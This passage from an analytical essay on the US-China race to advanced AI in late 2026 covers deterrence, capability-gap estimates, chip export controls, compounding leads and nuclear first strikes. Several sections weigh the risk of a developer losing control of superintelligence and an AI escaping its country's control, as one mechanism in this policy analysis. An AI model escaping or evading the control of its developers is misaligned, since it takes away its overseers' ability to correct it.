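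Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but could become more dangerous the longer it lasts, because better algorithms would reduce the need for giant data centres and better security might rule out quiet sabotage, leaving only missiles. They can't say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects whether or not anyone had agreed on rules for it, which is a good reply to anyone who rejects MAIM altogether because of the risk of escalation.

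### If the other side keeps going

The most important reply to these arguments is that if careful developers hold back, a less careful one will win. Katzke and Futerman state the reasoning fairly. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and then either dominate America or lose control. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build it.

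They answer that the 20% isn't fixed. If each side could check that the other was holding back, the figure might fall to 5%, and restraint would be safer. It's unclear whether the two countries could agree on such checks, but they could try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is. This leaves a gap in their case, since a government might reasonably become almost certain that its rival will race.

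Finishing first reduces the risk of losing control of superintelligence only if the winner can stop or contain a careless rival. Suppose a careful country would have a 10% chance of losing control and a careless one 40%. If the careful country holds back, the risk is 40%. If both finish, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 46%. The risk falls to 10% only if the careful country finishes first and prevents the other from finishing. That might require persuasion, sabotage or war, so supporters of racing need a plan for it.

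A country can also make a careless rival safer without winning the race. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a Soviet accident either. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing alignment research in the same way. A country could do this without a treaty, although some alignment techniques might also make a rival's AI more useful.

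These answers work better for countries than for companies, because a company that holds back can't threaten a foreign project or negotiate inspections as a government can.

### If dominance is real, or alignment is easy

Katzke and Futerman's argument is meant for a world where superintelligence gives its owner dominance. If it doesn't, a rival has less reason to attack, but there is also less to race for. If it does, *Against racing to AGI* loses one of its arguments, though its conclusion can still hold. If we reset the value of racing alone to 4 in the last column of the table, mutual restraint is still better, at 5. But for restraint to be the better choice, a country would then have to think its rival more likely than not to hold back, instead of just over one-third likely.

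Even if alignment proves easy, four of the five catastrophes on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list are still possible. They suggest that misuse may become more likely, since obedient AI is more useful to someone who wants to dominate others. China would also have more reason to fear an American superintelligence that did exactly what Washington told it.

If alignment turned out to be easy, the case against racing would still be weaker, because the winner would be much more likely to keep what it had won. For a government confident that it would use superintelligence well, the main remaining danger would be an attack by a nuclear-armed rival before the project was finished. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival would dare to attack.

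## Who the contenders are and how far apart they stand

In December 2026 the leaders are American and the nearest followers are Chinese. Most estimates put the followers two to eight months behind. The size of that gap affects whether a rival would steal the leading model, attack its data centres or wait.

### The contenders

Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, take turns in the lead. In November 2026, Anthropic released its flagship model Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 took first place from Carbon on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

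Two other American companies are trying to catch up. Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October. xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi suggested that SpaceX should probably give up and rent out its computers.

The strongest Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Alibaba followed with Qwen4-Max, which nobody outside the company can download. DeepSeek, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and the phone maker Xiaomi also compete. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest from a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems.

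Neither government builds these models itself. The American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. The government does more for American companies by restricting China's access to chips than by paying for research, and it can be a difficult partner. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran.

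China's government gives its companies more direction and some money. A state fund of about $8 billion supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Segal considers the state's stable relationship with companies one of China's advantages.

### Chips, money and people

According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in May 2025, and China had about 15%. That fivefold advantage is well short of the elevenfold one that Anthropic thinks tighter controls would have produced. China's share probably understates the computing power Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips in other countries.

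China's best individual chips are much less powerful than America's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The Huawei chip also has half the memory and reads from it at about a fifth of the speed. China can partly compensate by using more chips, if it can make enough of them.

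Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index (Caixin Global, 2026). The figure for China in the same index was $12.4 billion (Wilkins, *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*). The United States therefore received 23 times as much, but these figures exclude state money. If China had also spent its entire $8 billion state fund that year, the ratio would still have been 14 to one.

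China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, but many of them work in America. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and salaries at Chinese laboratories are about an eighth of those at American ones. But America's position could weaken, because the number of AI researchers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford data cited in SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*.

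China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. Qian argues that the extra electricity can't make up for the advanced chips China lacks, and that Chinese data isn't much of an advantage either. Laboratories in both countries start by training on largely the same internet data, which is mostly Western, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese.

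No third country has enough of these resources. By Segal's count, American organisations produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. Britain comes closest in one sense, because Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns the lab and supplies its chips. The closest independent company is probably Mistral, in France. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 147, and DeepSeek's R1, released that January, scored 139. Mistral has since released newer models, so its position may have changed.

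Governments in Europe, the Gulf, India, Japan and South Korea mostly hope to control some part of the supply chain, such as data centres or energy. Segal thinks they might never catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

### How to measure a gap

Epoch combines results from dozens of tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gives more weight to the tests that best distinguish between models. As with IQ, a score means little except in comparison with others. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

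In November 2026 Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, compared with 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch, the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step appeared. At that rate, the 5-point lead equals a little over four months of progress.

OpenAI caught up well before four months had passed. It released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and Epoch found the two models roughly level. OpenAI must already have been well into its work on Astra by the time Fable 5.2 came out. Dividing the point gap between two models by the trend shows how much ordinary progress separates them, which can be very different from how long the second company will stay behind.

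The most recent estimate for the best Chinese model measures its gap with closed models in days. Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its main index, so the AI engineer Sebastian Raschka used a fixed version called the Progress Index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains the method. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the earliest publicly available closed model that scored at least as well and counts the days between the two releases.

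Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Moonshot had started selling access to Kimi 12 days before it published the weights, so the lag was 52 days when Kimi first went on sale.

In early December, the best Chinese model scored about the same as the best American model had 93 days earlier, at the start of September. Fable 5.2 had since reached 368, 31 points above the Chinese model, and the 93-day lag doesn't indicate when a Chinese model will close that gap.

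Measuring the gap in points and in months can give different answers, even on the same index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January the best open-weight models had been 8 points and four months behind closed ones on Epoch's index. If the top score rose at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the top score rises in jumps and was rising faster than usual in early 2026.

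### Why the estimates disagree

Opinions about the gap can change completely with one release. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on the Intelligence Index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* By late November, Fable 5.2 had scored 65 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, and Tom's Hardware was warning that China might fall nine months behind.

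More systematic estimates differ too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's model-testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of 4.4 months for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

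| Estimate | What it compares | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7% | Users' preferences |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch's index |
| CAISI, 2026 | Leading American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Tests in five fields, some of them private |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch's index |
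| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | 4.4 months | Length of tasks that models can complete |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December | Fixed Progress Index |

Stanford's 2.7% is a gap in ratings, not time. The ratings come from Arena, a site where people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and they work much like chess ratings. If the leader had 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and by the usual formula people would prefer the leader's answers about 56% of the time. The percentage also depends on an arbitrary starting point. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the same 40 points would be a gap of 1.6%. And someone comparing two short answers can't easily tell which model would do better at a week's programming.

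Open-weight models usually lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found them eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

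A large gap on one test may separate companies rather than countries, though. Surge AI, a company that makes training data and tests, gave models 60 software tasks that require the judgement of a very senior engineer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 16.1%, so on this test Anthropic and OpenAI were far ahead of everyone else, including other American companies.

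A model's rank also depends on which tasks are tested. Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena for building the visible parts of websites, with a rating of 1,679 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest problems in the FrontierMath test, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder. An overall index averages results like these, and different averages can reverse the order. GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch's index until November, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on the Intelligence Index in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

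Some of those who measure the gap also have a stake in it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the contest, and it may not publish many more results. Zvi reported in *AI #172* in June 2026 that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations.

As of early December, the best Chinese model is probably about three months behind on well-known tests and probably further behind on unfamiliar work. That gap is small by the standards of Aschenbrenner's argument, but since 2023 no Chinese model has topped Epoch's index. SAN reports that Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of China overtaking the United States within three to five years at "below 20 percent".

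### Models that outsiders can't test

These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released to the public. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, and the public first got a model of that class in June. For those two months, anyone comparing only public models would have underestimated the American lead.

Companies still do not release some models to the public. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI does the same with GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS. Both companies are also still training or checking other models.

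Chinese laboratories presumably have unreleased models too, but they probably release their best work sooner because they have fewer paying customers and more need to attract attention. If so, the real gap is larger than the public one, though nobody outside the companies can check this. The order among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is even harder to know, because their public models are so close that a few weeks' delay for safety tests could change which company seems to lead.

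### Four ways to catch up

A follower can learn from the leader's work. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind all the leading models. The companies publish less now, but a release can help rivals by showing what is possible, even if the method is secret. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them. DeepSeek's R1 reached a similar level of performance 130 days later, by Raschka's count, and DeepSeek published its method.

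A company that downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can train it further on its own data and skip the most expensive part of the work. Since the best American models are closed, this mostly helps Chinese laboratories catch up with one another and smaller American companies catch up with those laboratories. Open models can still be hard to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips.

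Distillation also works on closed models, because a developer needs only the other model's answers to train on. It can collect them through accounts that hide its identity. Less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this without permission, and it hinted at sanctions. Moonshot maintains that Kimi K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture. The commentator 佘 lists four design changes that he thinks could not have come from distillation (*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 2026).

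Later events provide some evidence for both sides. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months no Chinese laboratory released a major flagship model. Many people took this gap as proof that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers the clearest counterexample. But K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, and Moonshot could have collected any distilled data before the defences improved. The next model that a Chinese laboratory trains from scratch will be a better test.

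The fourth route is theft and smuggling. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of Chinese firms. Smuggled chips are easier to find than stolen algorithms or training methods, because inspectors or reporters can sometimes trace the hardware. Banned Nvidia B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

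None of these routes gives a follower the leader's customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, and that their revenue will fund further progress.

### What the chip controls have done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has changed the rules often since then, sometimes loosening them. Early in 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip, in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS argued that this threatened one of America's main advantages.

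At first the loosening had little effect, because Beijing didn't approve the purchases. According to SAN, the sales still hadn't gone through by May, as Chinese officials debated whether to buy better foreign chips or protect the market for domestic ones. If Beijing had believed it was months from losing a race to AGI, it would probably have taken the chips.

In November Washington moved the other way and restricted chip rentals. Under the old rules, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia chips could still pay to use them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750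 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1% of the chips in one of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were already building in 2023 and 2024.

The rule applies even if the Chinese company rents through an intermediary, and it can cover chips already installed in foreign data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule can't explain much of the gap in 2026.

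Earlier pressure on rentals may already have had an effect. Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because it can't get enough advanced chips, and its GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. Chinese companies have reasons to blame American policy for delays, but a chip shortage would explain why a few Chinese laboratories can stay close to their American rivals on particular models yet struggle to release flagships as often.

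The controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips. Domestic chips made up almost none of China's AI chip market before 2023 and now account for more than 40%. Z.ai trained its GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to them. Egan and her CNAS colleague Michelle Nie want Washington to restrict both chips and chipmaking equipment, because that would affect what China can make for years as well as what it can buy now. China would probably have wanted its own chip industry anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the growth in domestic chips the controls caused.

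## Whether being first gives lasting dominance

In early December 2026 the best Chinese models were probably about three months behind the best American ones on well-known tests. For a lead like that to become lasting dominance, four things have to happen, and each has its own condition:

1. A country gets ahead in models. It must be ahead in the abilities that produce power, such as research and engineering, as well as on tests.
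2. It then improves faster than its rival. Its AI must speed up its own research by more than copying speeds up the rival's.
3. It gains wealth or military strength. It must turn better AI into goods or weapons before the rival has AI that is just as good.
4. Its rivals can't respond. They must be unable to catch up, join forces or threaten it with unbearable harm.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people who fear a Chinese lead mostly assert, without explaining how, that a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination. He also asks why their argument leaves out factories, energy and logistics. The usual answer is that a small lead will grow.

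### What a few months are worth

How much a lead in months matters depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose we measure capability by how much useful research a laboratory's AI can do in a day. If that amount doubles every year, a laboratory with a six-month lead can do about 1.4 times as much research as its rival. If it doubles every three months, the same lead equals two doublings, so the leader can do four times as much.

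A rival could make up for a ratio of 1.4 by spending more, but a ratio of four is much harder to overcome. If the doubling time stays at three months, the ratio stays at four, and the rival will reach the leader's current level in six months. For the ratio to grow, the doubling time must keep shrinking or the leader must slow its rival down.

Crossing a threshold first may matter less than people assume. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the United States would not gain supremacy just by reaching superintelligence a week before China. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably keep its power.

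### The intelligence explosion

The main reason to expect faster and faster doublings is that AI could take over AI research. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much faster each new model does research and how much more research the next improvement requires.

Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size needs 1.5 times as much work as the last one, it will take three-quarters as long, and progress will accelerate. If it needs three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow even though AI is doing all the research. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement will probably need more work than the last, but nobody knows how much more.

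Experiments are another limit, because researchers test ideas by training models, which takes time on expensive chips. If a project spends half its time on experiments and half on thinking and programming, an AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the project's speed. The AI might speed it up further by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Otherwise the project would need more chips, and chip factories take years to build. If experiments are the main bottleneck, the advantage goes to the country with the most compute, currently the United States, whether or not it was first.

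Tamay Besiroglu, who used to help run Epoch AI, doubts that "intelligence explosion" is a useful idea. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he compares it to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but much else had to change before economies were transformed.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), estimates the speed-up from automating AI research using figures from Eth and Davidson. They find that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling the available compute about every six months. Automation might make this progress three to six times faster, with a doubling every one to two months. At the current pace, today's three-month lead is equivalent to having 1.4 times as much compute as a rival. At the faster pace, it would be equivalent to having between 2.8 and 8 times as much.

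MiniMax reported that AI wrote 80% of its new code, which suggests that AI was already doing a good deal of the work in 2026. But that figure doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If research were only programming, having people write just a fifth of the code might make it five times as fast. People also have to decide what to build, check the results and wait for experiments, so the real gain is probably much smaller.

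If one company already had a self-reinforcing lead, it should be pulling away from the others. The public models don't show this, since OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's record-setting Fable 5.2 eight days later. This is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because several companies could be speeding up together and the best models may be unreleased.

An intelligence explosion would also have to end, since chips and energy are finite. If the leader reached the limits of its hardware, a rival with similar hardware and a six-month lag could get there six months later. The leader's advantage might be enormous until then, and whether it became permanent would depend on what the leader did with it.

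### Turning AI into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would change the balance between the United States and China. It proposes five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
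- political effects that follow from the other changes

A country could lose power through these mechanisms as well as gain it. Loss of control would hurt the country whose AI escaped, probably before anyone else. Domestic politics could also weaken the leading country, for example if AI put millions of its citizens out of work and they turned against the government. CNAS wants the United States to prepare programmes to cushion such effects on society.

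Stokes thinks AGI brings power only if it does particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, an AGI might design a superb submarine, but if the country's shipyards were booked for the next ten years, its navy would gain nothing until somebody built more shipyards.

Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the second-place country would still have time to recover. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), the responses he examines become steadily riskier, from diplomacy and a faster American programme to espionage and cyber operations. Stokes describes his method as informed speculation, so the five mechanisms are more useful as a checklist than as evidence that any of them will be strong.

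A major technology can also change which resources matter. CSET gives the example of railways, which benefited countries rich in the raw materials for steel. AGI could similarly benefit countries rich in factories or electricity.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

Sytsma's report is the most detailed attempt to say when an economic lead would last. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. He models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it on.

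Better AI gets more use, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Meanwhile the follower copies and invests, which closes the gaps. When hardware is plentiful, the core of the model comes down to two equations, simplified here:

- yearly change in the quality gap = *β* × (use gap) − *a* × (quality gap)
- yearly change in the use gap = *ρ* × (quality gap) − *b* × (use gap)

The numbers *a* and *b* measure how fast the follower catches up, and *β* and *ρ* measure how strongly each gap widens the other. If *a* and *b* are positive, the lead eventually grows when *βρ* is larger than *ab* and shrinks when *βρ* is smaller.

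Suppose the follower's efforts close each gap at a rate of 20% a year, and the two gaps start out equal. If each gap adds 10% of its own size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year and the lead fades. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year. In this model, whether the lead fades or grows depends on these rates and not on its original size.

A lead can reinforce itself in two other ways. One is an intelligence explosion, in which a lead in AI quality directly produces a larger one (*a* becomes negative in the equations). The other is through hardware. When chips and data centres are scarce, the leader can't use its AI as widely as it would like, which limits the gap at first. But the leader earns more, so it can build more data centres, use more AI and improve its models further. Slow investment delays this but doesn't necessarily stop it.

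Nobody knows the right values for these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of between three and 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. These are the results when investment responds quickly to higher productivity:

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
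|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start barely changes whether the lead fades. It mainly makes a growing lead become extreme sooner. Under either fast or slow investment, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap, and 96% of these involved an intelligence explosion. Another 80 runs got there through reinvestment in hardware, and two through the loop between quality and use alone.

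The percentages in the table depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they don't show that a six-month lead has about a 50% chance of producing a hundredfold gap. He drew the number that governs an intelligence explosion evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero makes the quality gap self-reinforcing. About five runs in eight therefore had an explosion built in. Someone who considered an explosion unlikely would choose a different range and get far fewer extreme outcomes. The upper limit of 0.5 also rests on the assumption that a quarter of the speed-up from automated research would last as a gap between the two economies, and there is no experience to check that against.

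Many of the other growing leads are too small to call decisive. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The model assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier, fewer leads would grow, and those would level off at a large but finite size. He leaves out alliances and loss of control, and assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and run reliably.

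Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times richer. The most effective policy he tried restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. In its strongest form, this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about a quarter. A follower might not have these options. The United States and its allies control most of the advanced chip supply, so they could use such a policy against China much more easily than China could use it against them.

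### Whether one country could outgrow everyone else

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks the more extreme question of whether a leader could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Being first couldn't give a country lasting dominance under ordinary exponential growth. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. AGI and robots might change this because a country could turn its output into more workers. More workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

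Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which an economy that starts at size *Y₀* has size *Y₀* / (1 − *kY₀t*) after *t* years. If two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.01, the larger is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 years and 11 times after 45 years. The larger economy's size becomes infinite at 50 years, so the formula must stop being accurate before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

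One objection Davidson considers is that countries trade, so what matters is the size of trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all other countries traded together without it, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world without allies, a country would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (An eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now about one to three, gives roughly that figure. The share itself can't rise eightfold, since that would put it above 100%.) America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

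No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries. A sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a country might accept that if its economy would soon be doubling every year, or might withdraw from trade gradually instead.

He finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. They can take apart a robot, distill the leader's models, or learn from a published graph that a new method works. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in an existing German factory, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid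 American companies from making some of their most profitable sales.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that spying and copying happen at human speed. If the leader makes decades of progress in a year, a design that takes a spy six months to steal will be long obsolete by the time the spy gets it home. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. This is a good argument about stolen designs, but it is weaker for stolen AI models, because a thief who copies the model also gets the system that does the research.

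Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the others, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely scenario is that a bloc of democracies extends its controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He holds this view tentatively.

Space is another possible route to lasting dominance, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60% of world output could seize 90% of the solar system's resources. If it couldn't, space would help to lock in existing dominance. Forethought's later podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance.

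### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A hundredfold economic lead doesn't necessarily let one country give orders to another. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear weapons.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon uses North Korea to explain what nuclear weapons changed. A country once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the side with more soldiers, tanks and factories usually won. A nuclear power can destroy the cities without winning a battle. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker country may win if it cares more about the result.

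To escape this, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that left its rival with practically no usable weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could provide both. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes a less exotic possibility, in which AI makes military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leader could then quickly build what it needed to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, while the rival struggled to build countermeasures in time.

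Fearon doubts that anyone could be confident in such a strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would then have only a 37% chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city.

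The defender would also respond, and many of the countermeasures Fearon describes are simple. It could build decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the ocean, the United States, Russia and China could put theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no enemy could hunt them. If missile defence became perfect, a country could smuggle bombs into its enemy's territory in advance, much as traffickers do with drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

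Fearon accepts that he would have no answer to an AI that could defeat all of these, for instance by controlling the minds of enemy generals. But he points out that nobody can plan for an AI that can do anything, and that no government could safely trust its own leaders with one.

The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the better objection that countermeasures have worked in the past because weapons improved slowly. Its hypothetical example is the United States getting intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could spread out their forces. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a year or two, a rival might know which countermeasures it needed but not have time to build them.

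So deterrence might fail for a while even if it holds in the long run. Many of Fearon's countermeasures don't require advanced AI, and a worried government could begin on them years before its rival had superintelligence. A government that waited would be in more danger. To strike first, the leading country would still have to trust an untested plan and be willing to start a nuclear war when it was already ahead. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare, expect countries whose deterrent seems to be failing to take serious risks to preserve it.

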